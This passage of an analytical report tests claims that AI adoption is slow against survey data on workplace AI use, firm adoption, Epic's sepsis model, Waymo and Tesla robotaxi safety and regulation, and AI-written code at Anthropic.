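For the two later dates, the saving per assisted hour is the bottom row divided by the top row. The August 2024 column is not comparable with the others because the survey team changed the time categories offered to respondents after that survey. Slightly fewer workers used AI in November than in August, so the rise from a midpoint of 2% to 4.1% probably comes mostly from the new categories. Across the comparable columns, the figure rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, or by about half, in a year and a half.

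If AI saves a quarter of the time people spend using it, as the essay assumes, using it for 6.3% of working hours saves 1.6% of them. Workers themselves estimate a saving of 2.2%, or a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the saving is still small compared with the share of people who use AI, but 2.2% is two and a half times the top of their range.

All these figures are rough. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many more hours they would have needed without AI, but nobody can observe how long the work would have taken. Users report their hours of use in broad brackets, such as one to four hours a day. According to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the published figure is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that the answers allow. Results for single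 industries vary sharply over short periods. In administrative support and waste services, the share of assisted hours rose from 1.6% to 8.2% within two quarters.

Sources also disagree about where the growth comes from. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. But Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours among people who use AI at work have been flat since November 2024, which suggests that the growth comes mainly from new users. Existing users could still be using AI more if newcomers who use it lightly are holding the average down.

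### Wide use, with gaps inside every occupation

Bick and colleagues call current uptake "widespread but shallow". Between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. More than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five occupations, but use exceeded 70% in only about one occupation in six and in no single task. Use ranged from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. It also varied among people who do nearly the same job. In 40% of occupations, between a fifth and a half of workers used AI.

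Some of these differences fit the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Economists' "exposure scores" predict how much AI could affect a job from the content of the job, but they explain only 5% to 53% of the variation in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or modest technical skills, while people with more autonomy at work use it more. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States with Europe and finds that use also depends on how firms manage staff and whether they encourage them to use AI.

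Bick and colleagues also find that people who use AI for one task tend to go on to others, and that those with more experience use it for more tasks, which points towards faster uptake. They suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn the tool where its benefit is obvious, and then apply it elsewhere. If so, workers will keep finding more uses for AI for years, even if the models stop improving.

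How often workers use AI varies as much as the range of tasks they use it for. In March 2026 the US Census Bureau asked workers about 11 kinds of task, and 55% said they had used AI for at least one of them. The Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 24% of those users had used it every day in the past week, 46% on some days and 30% not at all. So about 39% of all workers had used AI in the past week, and about 13% had used it every day.

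Other surveys give similar results. FRED Blog also reports 39% for weekly use. Gallup's February 2026 results, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), show that 13% of 23,717 employees used AI daily and 50% used it at all, up from 21% in mid-2023. But there are outliers on both sides. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) put daily use at work at 22% in August 2025. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's household survey found that only one worker in four used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

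### Why counts of firms run from 18% to nearly 90%

At the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), attributes most of the gap to what each survey counts. The Census Bureau's 18% is a share of firms, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The 41%, from Bick and colleagues, is a share of workers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta got 78% by asking executives whether their firm uses AI and weighting the answers by number of employees, so a bank with 10,000 staff counts as 10,000 workers even if only one department has the tool. Allen treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

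Other estimates vary for similar reasons. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's data by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. An index from Ramp, a corporate-card company, counts the businesses in its payment data that bought an AI product or service during the month. This leaves out free tools, AI features in other software, and how much anyone uses what the firm pays for, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents Ramp's index alongside a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which over a third of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. A chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every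 two weeks* shows the Census Bureau's latest national figure.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | September–October 2026 | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) | November 2025–January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% |
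| Yotzov and colleagues | Early 2026 (publication) | Firms that actively use AI, in four countries | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed, in Allen | November 2025 | Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau's series is the best guide to change over time, although changes in wording mean that its figures are not all directly comparable. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. It then rose by roughly a third in less than a year. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in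 October, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

Willison also recalls that in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same series that seemed to show large firms giving up on AI, with their rate falling from about 14% to 12%. A year later the dip looks like noise. The series may soon have another break, because since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the bureau to ask firms about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to mean AI.

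### A hundred million users, and one in a hundred

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls a popular chart perhaps the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. The chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than well-known apps. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparisons because Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. They also argue that ChatGPT's early users were curious people responding to publicity, and that growth then slowed, with only about 200 million users a year later. Above all, two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

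The slowdown in ChatGPT's growth did not last. It had 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and 1.2 billion by November, up 200 million in two months, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product manager. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach the same mark, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The comparison still favours ChatGPT because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a chatbot is useful even if the user's friends have not joined, but curiosity cannot explain growth of this size in a fourth year.

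Narayanan and Kapoor reported that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They took this as a sign of how far use lags behind availability. In an August 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the figure of under 1% applied to free users, while 7% of Plus subscribers used the models daily. After the release of GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, the shares rose to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers.

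The rise took days, and users had to do almost nothing. This is awkward for a strict reading of the four-stage account, because a better product removed a barrier that looked like habit. But it also fits the account's innovation stage, and the guide says that GPT-5 raised use dramatically. Daily use of thinking models was also a poor measure of diffusion. One reader replied in the comments on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that people do not need such a model to write a polite email or decide what to see in New York.

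### The case that uptake is fast

The most careful argument for fast uptake compares generative AI with personal computers. Bick and colleagues matched their questions to those the Census Bureau asked about computers between 1984 and 2003. They found that 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for the personal computer within three years. Besides their objection about price, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people may have used computers for more hours than generative AI, so AI adoption could even have been slower.

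The low price explains why chatbots spread so quickly, but employers and regulators face the same number of users whether people came because the tool was useful or because it was free. The point about hours of use is stronger, but the essay gives no figures for early computer users to compare with. Chatbot use of any amount has clearly spread faster than computer use did, but it remains an open question whether the same is true of hours.

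Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the internet to explain why AI adoption feels so fast. In the 1990s, people first encountered the internet at work or at a friend's house and waited for prices to fall before buying a connection. Early connections were slow and there were few websites, and people learned over several years as the internet improved. AI companies now release a new ability to everyone on the same day, and each user must decide at once whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling of speed as a cognitive bias. They later decided they had been wrong, though they think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster. They discuss instant deployment mostly as a burden on individuals, but the internet's slow arrival also gave schools, employers and legislators several years when few people had it.

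Spending on AI is another indicator of adoption. A commenter on the newsletter who worked on Epoch AI's study of adoption wrote that the annual revenue of AI companies has grown at some of the fastest rates ever, but cautioned that revenue from business customers can rise because newer models produce more text for the same query, and that subscribers may pay for a product they seldom open. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites a Bloomberg report from December 2026 that ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users. In February, OpenAI had counted over 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million business users. If the two counts cover the same plans, the number of paying users grew by about two thirds while the number of weekly users grew by a third.

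Usage data from AI companies also indicate deeper use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes that individuals probably use language models much more intensely than before, though it calls the evidence limited. Both findings are compatible with the flat hours among workers. OpenAI's data cover individual plans, and about 70% of that use is unrelated to work.

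The content of the chats is hard to interpret for the same reason. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that only 4.6% of requests are for coding help, while 28.1%, the largest share, are for practical advice. People may be using AI less for office work, or they may have moved that work to other products. OpenAI warns in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that such data understate use at work because they leave out its business plans and its coding tool, Codex.

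Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that adoption over the same period has followed the usual pattern, which sociologists have described for decades. Hype encourages experiments, early adopters show others what is possible, and most people wait until the technology is plainly useful. This pattern describes how people decide whether to adopt a technology, and it could hold at almost any speed of adoption.

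### Jobs, output and the way firms work

If firms had reorganised around AI, the effects should appear in employment and output, but so far firms report very little effect on either. Tabarrok compares firms' answers, two years apart, to a Census Bureau question about how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, the answers were almost the same. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

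This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with workers' reports of saving 2% of their time. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size, workers may keep some of the time for themselves, and some of the saving may be imaginary. In May 2025, ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* noted that official productivity statistics showed no marked rise from AI. In 2026, FRED Blog still described such a rise as a possibility for the years ahead. The executives predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees predict that it will raise employment by 0.5%.

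*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* provides the most direct evidence on changes in how people work. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any of their work. Workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not formally adopted it, and sometimes don't use it when their firm has.

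The working paper also finds that firms which use AI in more functions, and invest more in their operations around it, are more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for this, workers' use of AI for their own tasks has no significant link to headcount. The finding is a correlation, and a firm that was already cutting costs might both use AI more widely and cut jobs. Still, it resembles what happened with electric motors, which changed factories little until owners changed the layout. The finding supports the normal-technology view of how effects arise, but it also means that today's steady employment figures are weak evidence about what will happen when more firms reorganise.

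Some other studies of AI and jobs use weaker data. Several rank occupations by how many chats with an AI company's product seem to involve their work. Bick and colleagues think these rankings are probably inaccurate, because the software that sorts the chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation. It assigned more than 15% of OpenAI's chats to the task of editing documents, which official descriptions list for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document. Chat records also leave out people who do not use AI.

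### The measure that matters for risk

AI-assisted work hours and reorganisation within firms are the right things to measure for job losses and inequality, and the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. AI assists about one work hour in sixteen, most firms that use it do so in only a few functions, and very few have cut staff because of it. Workers and welfare systems have had some time to prepare, but the share of assisted hours is growing quickly enough that this may not be true in five years.

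Harms from conversation can arise from any use, including use outside work. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in one of every 100,000 users, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean 12,000 cases, even if the average user spends few hours on it. Companies can change a chatbot for all of these people overnight, before schools or health services can respond. Misuse requires even less adoption, because an attacker needs only access to a chatbot.

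Accidents depend on how much consequential work people hand over to AI without checking it, and neither the number of users nor the hours of use measures this well. Much use in risky professions is harmless, as when doctors have AI transcribe their notes. Hours are also becoming a worse guide as companies sell agents that work alone. Bick and colleagues ask how long people spend actively using AI, so if a worker spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for five hours, their measure counts only the ten minutes. Coding agents inside AI companies already work this way.

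Two thirds of adopting firms use AI only to assist people, which is the closest thing to a measure of delegation. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that businesses which connect Anthropic's models to their own software are much more likely than consumers to automate tasks. Neither source records what the systems may do without approval, or how often someone checks the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about accidents assumes that delegation will be slow in high-stakes work. A national survey of such delegation, repeated every few months, would test that assumption better than any of the figures they or their critics cite.

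## Hospitals and driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations take up AI slowly in high-stakes work should be strongest in hospitals and on the roads, where mistakes can kill people and regulators were already supervising long before AI arrived. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses a sepsis prediction tool and the self-driving car as its main examples from these fields. The car fits their argument better, although driverless taxis have spread faster since 2024 than the claim suggests.

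### Epic's sepsis tool

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model that scans patient records and alerts staff when someone seems to be developing sepsis.

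Narayanan and Kapoor trace the model's poor results in hospitals to a variable in its training data that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This variable predicts sepsis well in old records, because doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics quickly. But a doctor who orders antibiotics at noon learns nothing from an alert at one o'clock, even though a test on old records would count that alert as a success. Researchers call this problem leakage, because the data the model learns from contains information about the answer.

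In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the tool on 38,455 hospital stays. The results here come from a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

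According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the Michigan team excluded scores that the tool produced after a clinician had stepped in, which should have removed much of the advantage of the leaked variable. The tool then scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. Guessing would achieve 50%.

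Leakage may not explain the whole gap. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic used billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies.

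Narayanan and Kapoor blame complex models with unrestricted sets of variables, whose errors are hard to catch in testing. But the first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, similar to the older statistical methods that they find cautious organisations still use. Someone who saw the list of variables could have questioned the antibiotics without understanding the rest of the model. The version that Epic released in November 2022 is far more complex, combining many decision trees, and Epic's customers train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, and it ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time. The two studies differ in their patients and methods, so the comparison is rough, but complexity does not seem to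 have been the problem. Staff still received many false alarms, and accuracy varied considerably between institutions.

The tool is also an odd example of slow uptake, because hundreds of American hospitals were already using it when Wong and colleagues published their results. According to the later validation study, health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. The tool ran on electronic records the hospitals already kept, so they needed no new equipment. Few people knew how badly it performed, so safety concerns did not slow its adoption. The damage was limited because the tool could only send alerts, and doctors still decided on treatment. If it missed a patient's sepsis, the patient was no worse off than without it, unless staff had begun to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

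### Tested ability and hospital practice

Regulators have authorised many medical uses of AI since then, most of them for narrow tasks. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, the majority for reading scans. Some work without a doctor. In 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Doctors' everyday use of AI is broader but mostly less risky. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of physicians said they used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, and the most common use was documentation, such as visit notes and billing codes.

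A hospital can stop using an AI tool even when it works. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the London radiologist Susan Shelmerdine described a district hospital that used AI to pick out the most urgent chest X-rays. As AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026) reports, the share of patients who had a follow-up CT scan within the national target time rose from around 20% to nearly 50%. The average wait between an abnormal X-ray and the scan fell from about six days to three and a half. In 2025 the hospital withdrew the system because its funding ran out.

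The withdrawal supports the claim that adoption is slow, but the reason for it was financial, not safety. Regulation adds to the expense. *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could cost €29,277 a year for a single high-risk system. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a credible concern that high-risk AI is already regulated so heavily that "runaway bureaucracy" could result.

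Shelmerdine also reports that the tool moved work from other staff to radiographers, who take the X-rays. They had to explain suspicious findings to patients and arrange urgent scans, and were relieved when the hospital switched the tool off. Radiologists had come to depend on it, and some trainees could no longer report X-rays confidently without it. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI systems whose actions people can reverse, and they expect people who use AI to remain capable of supervising it. This hospital could easily switch the software off, but staff did not immediately regain some of the skills it had replaced.

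The gap between what AI can do in tests and how hospitals use it has grown. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients. The company published the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians.

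These scores are much stronger evidence of ability than an exam result, because the system had to decide what to find out next. But in a simulation every answer is ready and tests cost nothing, and the scores don't cover the parts of hospital work that usually delay adoption, such as deciding who orders the tests, who pays for them, and who is responsible when the system and the doctor disagree. Kicky van Leeuwen, another speaker at the congress, argued that hospitals' trials before launch often measure a tool's technical performance instead of its effect on patients, and that evidence that AI improves patients' health is still limited. She wants hospitals to keep monitoring a tool after launch, because scanners, software and patients all change.

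If a system is right twice as often as a doctor on hard cases, slow adoption also harms patients. The essay treats safety as the reason for caution in medicine, which was easier to defend when the tools were worse than the staff. Patients can also use AI without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, about one American adult in six said they used AI chatbots at least once a month for health information. FDA regulation, hospital budgets and doctors' liability do not hold up this kind of use. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow uptake in medicine therefore applies to medical institutions, and is a poor guide to how quickly medical advice from AI reaches the public.

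### Did safety make Waymo successful?

Driverless cars are the essay's main evidence that competition need not lead companies to cut corners. It compares four American companies:

| Company | Approach to safety, according to the essay | What had happened by April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Conservative deployment, voluntary transparency | Leader in safety outcomes |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, worse outcomes | Lost its licence and was about to close |
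| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive, accused of using customers as testers | Faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |

Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused success. Their case is strongest for Cruise, which fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. But Cruise fell behind because a regulator intervened, rather than because customers left for a safer competitor. They give regulation "a small but helpful role", in which several light-touch authorities set standards, gather evidence and can revoke licences if necessary. The threat of revocation seems to have mattered most in the Cruise case, so the example is less reassuring for industries that don't require licences.

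Money is another possible explanation. Waymo's owner, Google's parent company Alphabet, reportedly supplied $13 billion of the funds Waymo raised in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). An owner willing to pay for years of losses can afford both careful testing and a large fleet. But Cruise also had a rich owner, General Motors, so money alone does not explain the difference. Four companies are too few to separate the causes reliably.

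Waymo's safety record has become much stronger since the essay appeared. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

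Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file and that other researchers can check. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. Small errors in the method could not close a gap this wide. Deaths are harder to judge, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so very few would be expected even over the distance Waymo has driven. The human figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had its worst regulatory trouble of 2026.

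Tesla is a harder test of the theory. In March 2026, its robotaxi service was still confined to Austin, Texas, and only a few of its cars ran without a human to take over, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By September, Tesla was reporting a million unsupervised miles, but Waymo was about 200 million miles ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. In October, Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week, though Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally.

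Tesla has meanwhile attracted several investigations. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla itself had certified that the car met federal standards, and the agency wanted to know how far this depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. In October the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition included three videos and reported no crashes. Separately, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal crashes in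 which Tesla's driver-assistance software was reportedly on. That software requires a human driver to supervise it, and a report that it was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

None of this has stopped Tesla from expanding so far. If Tesla overtakes Waymo with a clearly worse safety record, that will be strong evidence against the claim that safety brings success. Waymo, which has the best-documented safety record, is still well ahead, and nobody has published comparable figures for Tesla's unsupervised cars.

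### Two slow decades, then a tenfold rise

The use of driverless cars has grown quickly after the two decades of development that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The figures below come from Oh (Sherwood News), Waymo (2026), and the forecasting company FutureSearch.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Oh |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | FutureSearch |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | Waymo |
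| March 2026 | 500,000 | Oh |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | FutureSearch |

Waymo's weekly rides rose tenfold in 22 months, fivefold in the first half of that period and twofold in the second. That is a fairly steady gain of about 20,000 weekly rides each month, which is rapid but far slower than the growth of a chatbot. The official figure has hardly moved since March, but FutureSearch estimates the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000, because weekly driverless miles increased from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. Waymo said in its *2025 year in review* (2025) that it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly improbable.

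Waymo drives 6 million miles a week, which is still only about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans travel by road. It had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. Someone who measures diffusion by share of all driving would still call Waymo's very slow, and taxi drivers in most American cities have had little competition from it so far. In San Francisco or Phoenix, where Waymo has driven most, its arrival may feel sudden.

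Waymo enters each city in stages, which explains both the speed and the limit of its expansion. It begins with trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in phases, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Its own staff ride before the public does. In Houston and Dallas, the first public riders came from a waiting list in February 2026, and anyone could hail a car by August, according to Waymo's blog. Six months is a short time for a city to get used to driverless taxis, and the company can go through the same steps in several cities at once. In July it was preparing to remove the human specialist from its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop still operates, but Waymo doesn't have to start from scratch in each city on the slowest part, making the car reliable enough to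 drive alone.

The slow innovation stage therefore did not predict how quickly driverless taxis would spread afterward. Anyone who concluded from the first twenty years that they would remain rare for another twenty would have been badly wrong about Phoenix. The long wait did help safety, because states had time to create permits and the federal government had time to require crash reports before the fleets grew. Another AI application might become reliable after a few months of development inside a company, and its use could then grow quickly before regulators had made similar preparations.

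### Eleven incidents on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). It paused them in May 2026 over safety concerns, and around the same time recalled its fleet because the cars might not stop for flooded roads (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). It later resumed the rides.

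Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. In a separate case, a car drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. The company then recalled all 4,488 vehicles, both for the closed-lane incidents and because the cars did not always stay stopped when police directed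 them by hand.

The department acted about as fast as a regulator can. It restricted the company with the best safety record in the industry two days after the last group of incidents, before anyone was injured. It could do so because Waymo needs its permit, and because a car in a construction zone is easy to see and identify. Because its cars share software, Waymo could apply the restriction to all of them at once. But shared software also means that every car could make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make different ones.

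Another California regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, took much longer over a different decision. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California on 21 November 2025. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported that a delayed state decision was still blocking the expansion and preventing Waymo from charging for rides in its newest vehicle. Narayanan and Kapoor favour having several regulators, which provides more than one chance to catch a problem but also means that one slow regulator can delay deployment, whether or not it has found anything wrong.

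### Permits, liability and visible harm

Three things slowed the adoption of driverless cars. A company needed permission to operate, at least in states such as California. It could lose its licence or a great deal of money if its cars hurt people. And when a car crashed, investigators could usually establish what had happened and whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pattern in aviation, where AI has had to meet existing safety standards because regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

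In transport, a failure damages the company's reputation immediately, whereas the harm from social media is still in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media, and they recommend gathering evidence early in new sectors to reveal harms.

Failures of medical AI can be harder to notice than those of driverless cars. Eleven harmless incidents were enough to take Waymo off California's freeways within days, but it took a study of 38,455 hospital stays to show that Epic's tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases at a major hospital. Patients with sepsis sometimes die even when their doctors do everything right, so a missed warning does not stand out. In this respect the tool was more like a social media feed than a car, even though it operated in one of the most heavily regulated sectors of the economy. The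 premise that high-stakes uptake is slow should therefore be limited to uses where someone must give permission and failures are easy to see, since a use can be very dangerous without meeting either condition.

Whether outsiders can see an AI system's failures depends partly on the law. A 2021 federal order requires companies with driverless cars to report even minor crashes, including many that a human driver would never mention to the police. Without those reports, outsiders would find it much harder to check Waymo's and Tesla's rates of serious accidents. Regulators could require something similar for hospital software, for instance by making hospitals compare alerts with final diagnoses and publish the results.

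General-purpose chatbots are harder to bring under such a system. A company can release one without a medical licence, and people can ask it about a fever and a recipe in the same conversation. The user may never tell a doctor about the advice, and the company may never learn what happened. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone with early sepsis to stay at home, the hospital will record a late arrival, and probably nobody will connect it with the conversation.

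## AI research inside the AI companies

Getting AI to patients or passengers can be slow because the developer needs hospitals or road regulators to cooperate, but an AI company can use its own models for research without anyone else's cooperation. It needs no permit for internal use, and it can let a model read its code and records without handing them to another firm. Its staff know the tool better than any customer could, and a mistake usually wastes computing time instead of injuring someone. The company is both developer and adopter, and adoption gives it more capable AI to use in the next round of research. This cycle would be recursive self-improvement if AI systems ever ran all of it without people.

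Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument about speed implies that AI companies will quickly adopt AI for their research. They argue that products improve quickly where a computer can simulate the task. Much AI research fits that description, because it consists of changing some code, training a small model and reading a score. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan remarked that their own field had faced the question of how to adapt to AI before law or journalism did.

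Fast uptake of AI inside AI companies is weak evidence about how quickly other firms will adopt it. But fast uptake still matters for risk because it could help AI companies develop new capabilities faster than hospitals, courts and regulators can prepare for them, even if those institutions are slow to use AI themselves.

### Claude's share of the code

Most of the public data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent for programmers. The amount of code an engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much.

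The change at Anthropic took about 15 months, while American factories took about 30 years to switch to electric motors. The comparison is unfair because it sets one enthusiastic company against a whole country's industry, but unlike the factories, Anthropic also had no old buildings to write off and no power company to wait for.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how their output with its newest model compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

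People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, ran a randomised trial with open-source programmers in early 2025. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In February, METR (2026) reported that when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These refusals make the effect of the tools harder to measure and probably bias the new estimate of the speedup downwards.

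Code review soon became the new bottleneck at Anthropic, because engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend having one AI system check another as a means of control, but Anthropic adopted this arrangement partly because people could no longer keep up.

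### From lines of code to faster research

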